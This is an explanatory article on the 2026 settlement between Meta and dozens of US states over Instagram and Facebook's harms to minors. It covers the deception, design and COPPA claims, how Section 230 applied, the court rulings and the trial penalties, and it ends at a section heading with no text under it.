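# What the 2026 Meta settlement over harms to children teaches about regulating platforms and AI products

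## What did Meta agree to, and which laws was it accused of breaking?

On August 26, 2026, Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by 47 US states, the District of Columbia and three US territories that it had designed the two services to hook minors and had misled the public about the risks. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and up to $17.1 billion (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*), depending on what its main competitors do. It must also change both services for users under 18. By default, teenagers will get two hours a day across the two apps and lose most access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can relax those limits. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, check ages more strictly and open its records to an independent auditor (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced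 limits on teen social media use*). The company admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California approved the agreement the same day, hours after the parties filed it, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, particularly girls. A bipartisan group of attorneys general from eight states then led a joint investigation, according to the Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, whose job includes suing companies on behalf of the state's residents. An AG does not have to act for a particular injured child, and can ask a court for penalties payable to the state and for an order that changes how a company operates. The states sued in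 federal court on October 24, 2023. The trial opened on August 18, 2026, and the two sides announced the settlement during its second week.

### Who signed, and why the counts differ

News reports put the number of states at between 27 and 48, and some of these figures are correct counts of different things. The agreement has 51 signatories. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico.

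Twenty-nine states were plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit, according to Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the filing in which they and Meta asked the judge to approve the deal. Ortutay and Chan count nine other attorneys general who had sued in their own states. The Wisconsin Department of Justice says the agreement resolved the federal case, the separate state cases and other claims by the signatories. This is why the agreement has 51 signatories, more than the number of plaintiffs in the federal case.

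Only four of the 29 states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were trying their consumer protection claims in August. About two dozen more had joined that trial on the claim about children's data, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports 27 attorneys general, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports 33 states in the federal case, but neither figure matches the list of plaintiffs in the motion.

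The difference between the 29 and the 51 matters in practice. Gonzalez Rogers's order resolved the federal case. Each signatory still needs its own consent judgment and receives none of the guaranteed yearly payments until a court enters it, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication that worked from the court documents.

Three states did not sign. Texas made its own deal for over $1 billion, with stricter age verification and a two-hour daily limit, which its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced the same day. Reports of 48 states or $18 billion generally include Texas. New Mexico, which had its own lawsuit against Meta, stayed out, as did Florida, even though it was one of the eight states that led the original investigation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the sum "weak" and "pennies on the dollar", as quoted in Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take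 Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*.

### What the states alleged

The states accused Meta of deceiving the public, building features that induce compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13. They brought the first two claims under their own consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. California's attorney general, for instance, relied on the state's False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law. The claim about children's data rests on a federal statute.

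The states also accused Meta of deception, alleging that it knew its services were riskier for the young than it told users, parents and the public. They said internal studies showed that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company acknowledged. Their case also covered safety features such as Instagram's "Take a Break", which nudges children to close the app. The states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about the feature on August 25, the day before the settlement. They accused him of promoting it in public even though very few teenagers used it, Michigan Public reported.

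To win a deception claim, the state generally has to show that what a company told its customers differed from the truth in a way that was likely to mislead them about something that mattered to them. Because the state does not have to prove that Instagram made any particular teenager ill, deception is the easier of the two consumer protection claims to bring when the science of harm is disputed.

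To win an unfairness claim, a state has to persuade a court that Meta's product features do real damage. Many states borrow the test that federal law sets for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Under it, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The states alleged that Meta used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" the young, according to the summary of the complaint in their motion with Meta. The changes Meta accepted suggest which features they had in mind: notifications at night and in class, feeds that encourage endless scrolling, visible like counts, and filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. Meta disputed the claims throughout and maintained that its actions were reasonable and lawful.

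The accusation about data rests on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). COPPA applies to an online service if it is directed at children or its operator actually knows that a particular user is under 13. The operator must notify parents and get their consent before collecting the child's personal data. State attorneys general can enforce the act in federal court if they notify the FTC, and the COPPA claim brought a dispute largely about state law before a federal judge.

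Facebook and Instagram do not allow accounts for children under 13, but children open them by giving a false age, so the argument was mostly about what Meta knew. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the act's notice and consent requirements. She left for trial the question of whether Meta knew about its under-13 users. She also found genuine disputes of fact over deception and harmful design, as JURIST reported, and refused to end the case before trial.

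### Why the states sued over features and statements

A post that glorifies an eating disorder may well hurt a teenager who reads it, but a state can rarely sue Meta over the post. The main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for content that other people post. Someone harmed by a post can usually sue only the user who wrote it.

The other obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government, including a state's attorney general, from restricting lawful speech except on narrow grounds. Harm to some readers seldom justifies a restriction. Courts have also treated some of a platform's decisions about which posts to display as the platform's own speech. A state that ordered Instagram to stop recommending a category of lawful posts would immediately face a constitutional challenge.

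The states therefore focused on Meta's own statements and product design. Meta's false statements about its product fall outside Section 230 because Meta is their author, and misleading commercial speech gets very little protection under the First Amendment. Design claims, in which the plaintiff argues that the product's features rather than the content it carries caused the harm, are less secure. A midnight notification is fairly easy to separate from the post it announces, but an endless feed is harder to separate from the posts in it, and Meta has always argued that people scroll because of the content.

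Individuals and school districts have also filed thousands of similar lawsuits, which the settlement does not directly affect, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group. Many of the school districts claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river. A court can order whoever caused the nuisance to stop and to pay for repairing the damage. The districts argue that the platforms damaged the mental health of students generally and left schools to bear the cost. The 29 states' federal case relied instead on consumer protection law and COPPA.

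Federal courts handle this many lawsuits through multidistrict litigation (MDL), which puts related cases before one judge for pretrial work, such as exchanging documents and deciding which claims can proceed. The states' lawsuit was part of MDL 3047, the group of social media cases before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. A separate group of cases is going through California's state courts.

No judge could try thousands of cases one by one, so courts begin with bellwether trials, in which one case or a few go first and the result guides the settlement of the others. The defendants chose the school districts' first federal bellwether from among hundreds. Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta had all settled it by May 21, 2026, before any verdict, according to *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026), a campaign group's press release. The next one, brought by the Tucson Unified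 School District, was due in January 2027. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes the states' August trial as a bellwether too, with four states going ahead of the rest. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it helps everyone else judge what a jury is likely to believe and how much it might award.

### What a consent judgment is

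The August agreement was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. If Meta breaks it, the states can go back to that court, and the judge can punish the company for contempt, whereas breaking an ordinary settlement contract would require the states to bring a new lawsuit. In exchange, Meta received a release, in which the states gave up their legal claims over the conduct they had alleged.

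Under the standard that the states and Meta cited in their motion, a judge approving such a deal must find the judgment "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with law and public policy. The terms must also fall within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the laws behind it. The judge does not decide who was right. Gonzalez Rogers spent the morning of August 26 questioning both sides. According to the Daily Journal, she largely supported the agreement but worried about ways around the new parental controls. She signed it that day.

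A settlement's terms can go further than what a judge would impose on an unwilling company, because the defendant agrees to them. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, called the relief "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in his office's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). Weiser helped negotiate the deal and had reason to praise it, but his legal point is sound, because a daily time limit for teenagers would have been hard to win in court over Meta's objection.

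The settlement ended the trial in Oakland before Meta had presented its defence, so the jury never decided whether Meta lied or whether its features harmed anyone. A parent who sues Meta next year cannot cite the settlement as proof of either.

The settlement also did not create a precedent, meaning a court's ruling on a point of law that other courts must follow or may find persuasive. The parties agreed that it sets no standard of care and serves as no precedent in states that did not sign or in other countries. The June ruling is closer to a precedent because a judge applied the law to disputed arguments, but a ruling by a single federal trial judge does not bind other courts.

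A statute can cover a whole industry and let injured people sue, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The consent judgment imposes duties only on Meta, most of which lapse after ten years, and only the participating governments can enforce it. If Instagram's overnight block fails, a parent in Ohio can complain to the state's attorney general but cannot sue Meta for violating the agreement.

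Florida did not join the settlement but is trying to use it against Meta. On October 7, 2026, Uthmeier asked a state court to make Meta verify ages and curb addictive features, arguing that the settlement shows the company can do so, as Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features* reports. He also wants the court to bar children under 14 from both services, according to WFTV's *Florida AG seeks to ban users under 14 from Meta platforms* (2026). The agreement contains a clause meant to keep it out of evidence in other cases, based on a federal rule that stops parties from using a settlement to prove a disputed claim. But Florida did not sign that clause, and it is offering the settlement to show that the changes are feasible, not that Meta broke the law. Once the limits are in effect in 47 other states, Uthmeier will be able to cite them rather than the agreement.

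## How did claims over harm to children get past the platforms' legal protections?

When the states began investigating Instagram in 2021, the main federal law protecting children online was COPPA, which did not cover most of what worried them. It has no rule about how a service holds a child's attention, and it stops applying when the child turns 13. It also gives companies a reason not to look for users under 13, because courts read its "actual knowledge" test as requiring more than that the company should have known about them. In 2020, Meta staff wrote in an internal memo that the company had given less priority to finding under-13s because knowing about them put compliance at risk, and that this "incentivizes not knowing". Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the memo in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026), her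 last major ruling before the states' trial.

State consumer protection law covers much more than COPPA, but Section 230 was an obstacle to using it against platforms. Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York defamation cases, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In 1991, a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter it carried because it had exercised almost no control over it. In 1995, a state court held Prodigy, another online service, liable for a user's post because it removed some offensive posts and so had acted like a publisher. These rulings made it safer for a service to moderate nothing. Congress reversed that result in 1996 by providing that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

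Judges read those words broadly. Publishers decide what to print, when, for how long and for whom, so the protection came to cover the features that arrange posts as well as the posts themselves. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a mother's suit against a website whose algorithm had connected her son with a heroin dealer. The same year the Second Circuit, in New York, held that Facebook kept its protection even though its algorithm suggested Hamas's posts to users. A man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app, argued that the app was defective because it lacked basic safety features. The courts rejected his claim, reasoning that he was really complaining about a failure to remove posts. In each case, the injury came through something another user had written.

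### From content to design: *Lemmon v. Snap*

Snapchat once offered a filter that showed the user's speed. Three boys died when their car hit a tree after reaching up to 123 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the app shortly before to record the speed, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Snap Decision Limits Section 230 Immunity*. The parents of two of the boys sued Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design in 2019. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit revived it on May 4, 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*, an opinion by Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw.

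The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care that its product is not more dangerous than useful. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without altering anything its users posted. It also didn't matter whether the boys shared the footage, because the danger came from driving fast to record it.

*Lemmon* gave plaintiffs a narrow way around Section 230. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the claim had to be independent of the content users made with the filter. The parents could not have held Snap liable for showing their sons other people's speeding videos. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter* (2021), thought the opinion might mean that Section 230 never covers defective design. He thought it more likely that the law still applied wherever the alleged defect produced third-party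 content, which would cover most lawsuits. That made a claim over an Instagram feed much harder to win than one over a speed filter.

### The 2021 disclosures and the complaint

The Wall Street Journal published its reports on Meta's internal research four months after *Lemmon*. Academic studies had already suggested that Instagram harmed some girls, but the reports were legally valuable because they revealed what Meta knew. To prove deception, it helps a great deal to show that the company's own researchers had told its managers about the harm while its executives were saying something else in public.

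The disclosures also prompted Congress to question those executives, and their answers gave the states new statements to challenge. Three of the four statements about addiction that Gonzalez Rogers discusses in her 2026 ruling come from congressional hearings in 2021. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, told senators that she disagreed with calling its products addictive. Mosseri testified that he did not believe the research suggested they were.

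The states' investigation took about two years. Some state laws give an attorney general only three years to sue over a deceptive statement, but in 2021 Meta and the states agreed to pause that time limit, so the states could still sue over most of the older statements.

On October 24, 2023, 33 states filed a 217-page joint complaint. Florida filed its own federal suit that day, and Massachusetts sued in its state courts. Four of the 33 had left the joint case by June 2026, leaving the 29 plaintiffs in the settlement papers. The complaint drew heavily on the words of Meta's employees. It cited an internal estimate that 4 million children under 13 were using Instagram in the US in 2015, around 30 percent of all 10- to 12-year-olds. It also described an internal argument over filters that imitate plastic surgery. The states alleged that one employee wrote that the outside experts were nearly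 unanimous about the harm, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, vetoed a permanent ban on them.

The states used such material in their claims about Project Daisy, Meta's 2020 test of hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. According to the complaint, Meta's researchers found that hiding likes reduced harmful social comparison and recommended doing so across Instagram, while other staff predicted that it would reduce revenue. Meta made it optional. In May 2021, Mosseri told reporters that there had been very little impact and that the result was neutral. The states' claim that the like counts were an unfair design failed, but their claim that Mosseri's explanation was deceptive survived.

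### How the court sorted the features

Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the case before either side had to produce evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Meta argued that Section 230 barred most of the claims. The states answered that they were suing over features the company had built itself.

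The judge did not fully accept either position. In 2023, when she ruled on the claims of injured individuals, she had examined the platforms feature by feature. She did the same for the states' claims on October 15, 2024, in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024). For each feature, she asked whether Meta could fix the alleged defect without changing which of its users' posts it published, when, and to whom.

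Infinite scroll failed that test. The states objected that the feed has no natural end, but Meta would have to show fewer posts to give it one, and deciding how much to publish is a publisher's job. Notifications failed too, because the judge held that an alert about another user's post is part of publishing that post.

The states' claim over filters that alter a user's appearance got past Meta's legal protections. The states say a girl is harmed by making and looking at a "corrected" picture of her own face, even if she never posts it. Meta could remove the filters without changing any post on Instagram. This reasoning is close to that in *Lemmon*.

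Section 230 also barred the unfairness claims about disappearing posts, counts of likes and the recommendation algorithm. Two other claims went ahead. One was about tools for limiting time on the app, which the states said were built so that teenagers could easily dismiss them. The other was about the option to run up to five Instagram accounts at once, which can help a teenager get around a time limit.

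The states fought hardest over the algorithm. They compared it to a slot machine because it delivers rewards at unpredictable intervals, which they said could keep a child up at night whatever the posts were about. Gonzalez Rogers thought this argument helped Meta, because earlier cases had protected algorithms for being neutral about content. The states also could not identify a way to change the algorithm without affecting Meta's publishing decisions.

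The remaining claims still had to meet the legal test for unfairness. Meta said the states had not shown the kind of substantial injury the law requires, which is usually financial. The judge replied that eating disorders are real, diagnosable conditions, and that a small harm to a very large number of people can be enough. Meta also cited cases in which courts found that gamblers could have avoided their losses, but none of the cases it cited involved adolescents.

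The states kept their unfairness claims but lost a central part of them. They could no longer argue in the judge's court that it was unfair to design endless feeds, notifications and recommendations, the features most people have in mind when they call Instagram addictive. Meta still accepted limits on notifications and like counts in the August settlement.

### Why deception claims avoid most of the problem

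Meta wrote its own press statements, and in 2024 it did not ask the judge to apply Section 230 to the claims that some of them were false. A state could therefore sue Meta for lying about infinite scroll, even though it could not sue over the feature itself. The remedy is also consistent with Section 230, because a company can correct a misleading statement without changing or removing any posts.

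Meta's reports on harmful content became one of the disputed examples. In the third quarter of 2021, the company reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views on Instagram. In an internal survey from the same period, 28.3 percent of users said they had witnessed bullying on the app in the previous seven days. Both figures can be true, because 0.05 percent is one view in 2,000, and an active user might well see 2,000 posts in a week. The states objected that Meta published only the figure that made bullying sound rare. Meta defended its reports, and Gonzalez Rogers held that this was a factual dispute she could not settle on a motion to dismiss.

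Meta had a better defence for its vaguer statements. The law allows "puffery", meaning general boasts that no sensible customer relies on, and the judge agreed that calling Instagram a "safe and supportive community" might be mere puffery. But she would not consider the statements one at a time, because the states were alleging a campaign that lasted years. In one of their weaker examples, the states contrasted Mosseri's 2021 description of Instagram's negative effect on teenagers as "quite small" with an internal finding from 2019 that the average effect on users was "slightly negative". A jury could easily have decided that the two meant much the same.

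A failure to warn is harder to deal with under Section 230 than a false statement. The states said that Meta should have warned people about addiction, and the Ninth Circuit had ruled both ways on claims of this kind. In 2016 it let a woman sue a modeling website. She alleged that the site had learned from outside sources that two men were using it to find rape victims, and had not warned her. In 2024 it rejected a claim that the makers of an anonymous messaging app should have warned teenagers about bullying, because the claim was really about their failure to moderate the messages. Gonzalez Rogers let the states' theory continue, even for features whose design Section 230 protected, but said she was skeptical of it.

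### Massachusetts takes the opposite view of infinite scroll

On April 10, 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously reached the opposite conclusion about almost the same features. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars claims that a platform knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026).

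The courts disagree about what "publisher" means in Section 230. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took its meaning from defamation law, where a publisher's liability depends on both spreading a statement and what the statement says. On that reading, Section 230 applies only if the plaintiff blames the company for the content of somebody's post. Massachusetts instead claimed that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and disappearing posts keep children on Instagram whatever they are looking at. The same point had counted against the states in Gonzalez Rogers's court. The Massachusetts justices said in a footnote that they were "not persuaded" by her rulings, noting that she did not appear to have considered the word's common-law origins or the history of the statute.

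Meta argued that its features could not addict anyone without posts to display. The court accepted that the features need some content to work, but said the source of the harm is what matters. It found that in nearly all the cases Meta relied on, the harm could be traced to what someone had posted. Appeals courts continued to reject claims of that kind in 2025. The Fourth Circuit dismissed a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for promoting racist material, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed one that blamed Grindr for matching adults with children.

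Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the court had severely limited, and perhaps eliminated, Section 230 in Massachusetts. "Eliminated" looks overstated, given how many of the older dismissals the court approved. But there is a real worry that almost any complaint about a harmful post can be rewritten as a complaint about the feature that delivered the post, and judges will have to tell the two apart.

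The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle to these claims than Section 230. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argued on Meta's side that "publication is not a public nuisance" and compared the case to an old panic over comic books, Legal Newsline reported. The court did not decide the First Amendment question because it had limited the appeal to Section 230.

A trial judge applied the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's ruling to TikTok within weeks, as Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims* (2026) reports. In June Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to appeal the ruling. Massachusetts then joined the August settlement. The ruling binds only Massachusetts courts.

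### What was left for the jury

By the spring of 2026 both sides in the federal case had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, and each asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment. A judge grants this only when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. On June 29 she denied Meta's request entirely and granted the states' request on one point.

Meta's main defense to the deception claims was that "social media addiction" is not a diagnosis. Neither of the standard manuals of mental disorders lists it, so Meta argued that an executive who denied Instagram was addictive could not have said anything false. The judge thought this too technical. The executives had not been talking about diagnoses, and a jury could reasonably take them to mean that the apps were not built to make teenagers use them compulsively, which would be untrue if the apps were built that way.

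She also found enough evidence of what the speakers knew. One employee had written that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" at talk of dopamine. Meta objected that its staff's opinions do not prove what its executives believed. But staff had emailed research on problematic use to Zuckerberg, with Mosseri copied on at least one message. Zuckerberg had also agreed under oath that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

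Meta also raised two constitutional defenses. It argued that the right to petition the government protected what its executives told Congress. The judge pointed to evidence that Meta had planned to spread the same messages to parents and the press, and held that a company cannot protect a public statement by also making it to Congress. Meta said that other remarks were opinions on a matter of public debate. The judge answered that they might equally be commercial speech meant to reassure customers, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. She left that question for trial.

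This was a limited victory for the states. They had collected more than a hundred statements, but neither side had told the judge which ones the states would rely on. She therefore ruled only that the deception claims as a whole could go to trial, and ordered the states to list the statements they would use.

For their unfairness claims, the states could rely only on the filters, the time-limit tools and the multiple accounts. Meta argued that nobody had separated the harm done by these three features from the harm done by social media in general, including the parts that Section 230 protects. This was probably Meta's strongest argument, but Gonzalez Rogers rejected it briefly, referring to her earlier rulings. She found enough evidence in Meta's documents and the expert reports for a jury to consider. One internal document suggested that tools such as Take a Break "weren't effective at reducing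 behaviors". The jury would still have had to decide how much of the harm to teenagers came from features such as a break reminder that was easy to dismiss.

The COPPA claim depended on what Meta knows when it suspends an account that it thinks may belong to a child. If a user changes their birth date to show that they are under 13, Meta locks the account and deletes it unless the owner proves otherwise within 30 days. The states argued that such a user has told Meta their age. Meta replied that many are adults, and an employee had reported that about 70 percent of these accounts seemed to belong to people involved in fraud who hoped Meta would delete the evidence. The judge remarked that this still left the remaining accounts. The states also accused Meta of willful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge, for failing to act against accounts linked to those it had already suspended.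 The judge left these issues for trial, along with whether Meta had aimed any part of its services at children.

The states' only outright win was on notice and consent. It followed from Meta's position that it did not have to notify parents or get their permission.

She also considered a newer allegation that Meta had used data from suspected under-13s to train its AI models. Meta denied it, and she found that the facts were in dispute. But she rejected Meta's argument that COPPA does not cover data a company collected before it learned the user was a child.

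### The Ninth Circuit declines to decide

Meta had appealed the 2024 ruling before trial. Its lawyers told the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 that the claims went to "the heart of what the statute intends to protect", as Atkins reported in *Section 230 Knocks Down Addiction MDL, Meta Tells 9th Circ* (2026). Colorado's solicitor general, Shannon Stevenson, replied for the states that Meta could fix the features without looking at any user's content, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

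A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Courts make an exception for immunity from suit, the right not to face a trial at all, because a trial would destroy that right before an appeal could protect it. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it this immunity by providing that "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that those words establish only that federal law overrides state law. It treated Section 230 as a defense to liability but did not decide whether that defense barred the claims, and Meta could raise it again on appeal if it lost.

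The Massachusetts court had interpreted the same words the opposite way in April. It allowed Meta an early appeal, then ruled against it on the substance. Because of this difference, smaller companies that would eventually win under Section 230 may still have to pay for years of litigation in the western states, and some will find it cheaper to delete lawful posts whenever somebody threatens to sue.

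The panel also refused to postpone the states' trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). Opening statements began eight days later, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether Section 230 protects infinite scroll. The states gave up their chance at a ruling on that question when they settled, but the individuals and school districts suing in the same court can still seek one.

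## What happened in the 2026 trials, and why did Meta settle?

When the states' trial opened in Oakland in August, Meta had already lost two jury trials over harm to children that year. Both verdicts came in March. In Los Angeles an injured user had sued for negligence, and in Santa Fe a state had sued for deception.

### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. Her lawsuit was the first bellwether, or test case, among those in California's state courts. Snap settled with her on January 20, and TikTok agreed to settle a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial.

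The jury found that both companies were negligent in designing or operating their services, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm. It also found that the companies knew the services could be dangerous for minors and did not adequately warn of the danger (Ortutay, *Meta heads to child safety trial facing financial damages*, 2026). K.G.M. won about $6 million in total from the two companies.

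### New Mexico's two awards

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, largely over sexual exploitation. Investigators had opened accounts in the names of fictional children, and these accounts received sexually explicit images even when the supposed child had shown no interest in them. Torrez claimed that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about safety, and that its services were a public nuisance. A Santa Fe jury heard the first claim between February 2 and March 24. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second without a jury in May, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

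The state asked the jury for about $2 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that the state estimated 208,700 teenagers in New Mexico used Facebook and Instagram, and wanted the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of them under each of two consumer protection laws. The jury accepted the $5,000 penalty but counted only 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million.

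On August 6, twelve days before the Oakland trial opened, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He found that New Mexico was in a teen mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, a news site). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million will fund treatment for young people, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). He also ordered Meta to make five years of supervised changes to its services in New Mexico, including time limits for minors.

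The two awards total $942 million, and Meta is appealing. Investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments against Meta, which made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

### The Kentucky school district

Meta and its three co-defendants settled the school districts' first federal bellwether case in May, before it was due for trial in June. The plaintiff, Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky, wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year program to counter the mental health and learning problems it blamed on social media (Ortutay, 2026, *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*). The companies did not announce the terms, but JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026) puts the total at $27 million, with Meta paying $9 million. No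 court ruled on whether a school district can recover such costs under public nuisance law.

### Nine days in Oakland

The eight jurors who heard the four lead states' case had only an advisory role. Judge Gonzalez Rogers would decide both liability and penalties herself (Sataua, *Meta faces a $1.4 trillion threat*, 2026).

Megan O'Neill, for California, told the jurors that Meta's business was to hook users, hold them, harvest their data and hide the truth. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, replied that the company had been sensitive to the risks to teenagers, had tried to address them and had not deceived anyone. The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta for eight years. He testified that Mark Zuckerberg had not told the truth in 2021 when he publicly denied putting profits over safety, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony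 in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

Much of the later testimony concerned Instagram's Take a Break reminder. Its adoption rate was 1.8 percent, according to internal documents reported by the Australian broadcaster SBS. When Instagram launched the feature in December 2021, Adam Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90 percent of the teenagers who turned it on had kept it on. In his testimony, he acknowledged that only a low single-digit percentage of teens had used it before Instagram made it the default. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Both percentages could be accurate, but this was a good example for the states' deception claim because a parent who saw only the 90 percent figure would have thought the tool far more useful than it was.

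George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that his team had wanted to turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. They did not get approval, he said, because of the likely effect on how long and how often people used the app. He also said he was told that the team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits, and that what he saw at work supported this. His testimony is one former employee's account.

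Jurors also saw an internal document about how Meta responds to regulators, which included the words "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he did not remember whether he had written them, Ortutay reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (2026).

### From $4 million to $1.4 trillion

In June, the states told the judge they would calculate penalties by multiplying the fines in state law by the number of violations, which they would base on how many young users Meta's conduct had affected. Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026) reports that the states' detailed filings were sealed, so the public learned of the $1.4 trillion total from Meta's response on July 6. The total was close to Meta's entire market value and included disgorgement, which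 means giving up profits made from illegal conduct.

The total depended mostly on what counted as one violation. In *The Trillion-Dollar Lawsuit Against Meta Doesn't Compute* (2026), Turner Loesel, an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, describes the states' method, relying on Meta's filing. He says some versions counted every teenager who had an account. Others counted a teenager once for each month in which their use averaged more than a set amount, which could be as little as half an hour a day. With a $5,000 fine, the maximum in New Mexico, a teenager counted once adds $5,000 to the total, but one who passes the threshold every month for two years adds $120,000.

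Meta argued that each fine had to be for a separate act of wrongdoing by the company. It said the states had multiplied the maximum fine by the number of qualifying teenagers, whether or not they had encountered the disputed features, and had counted some users twice. It also argued that such a large penalty would violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and pointed out that the states' tobacco settlement had come to only $206 billion.

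Meta's way of counting would have produced a tiny penalty. The states were challenging about 130 statements, according to Courthouse News, and at $5,000 each the penalty would be $650,000. Meta proposed $4 million. KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* reports that Gonzalez Rogers called the states' proposals extreme and found Meta's underwhelming for a business of its size.

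On July 17 the states told the judge they were unlikely to seek the largest figure, $1.4 trillion, though they still wanted to be able to show it to the advisory jury (Dinzeo, 2026, *US states say $1.4 trillion Meta penalty unlikely*). SBS reported during the trial that they would seek around $200 billion. The states never officially named a sum, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mentioned Meta's annual revenue of about $200 billion as a yardstick (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). The lower figure therefore seems to be based more on Meta's size than on any count of violations.

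New Mexico's verdict is probably a better guide to what Meta might have had to pay. The four states have about 28 times as many people as New Mexico, and 28 times $375 million is $10.5 billion. The comparison is rough because the states' laws and claims differed and the New Mexico jury heard a great deal about sexual exploitation. It also leaves out the COPPA claim and all the other states' claims.

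A second New Mexico case has since shown that a much larger penalty was possible. According to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, a jury found in September that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and other matters, and on October 21 a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. That is more than Meta will pay 47 other states combined. If the same maximum of $5,000 per violation applied, 26 lies would cost only $130,000, and a $25 billion penalty would require five million violations, so the judge must have counted something much closer to people reached than to statements made. The case was not about children, and the order came two months after the settlement, so it cannot have influenced Meta's decision to settle.

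### Why Meta settled when it did

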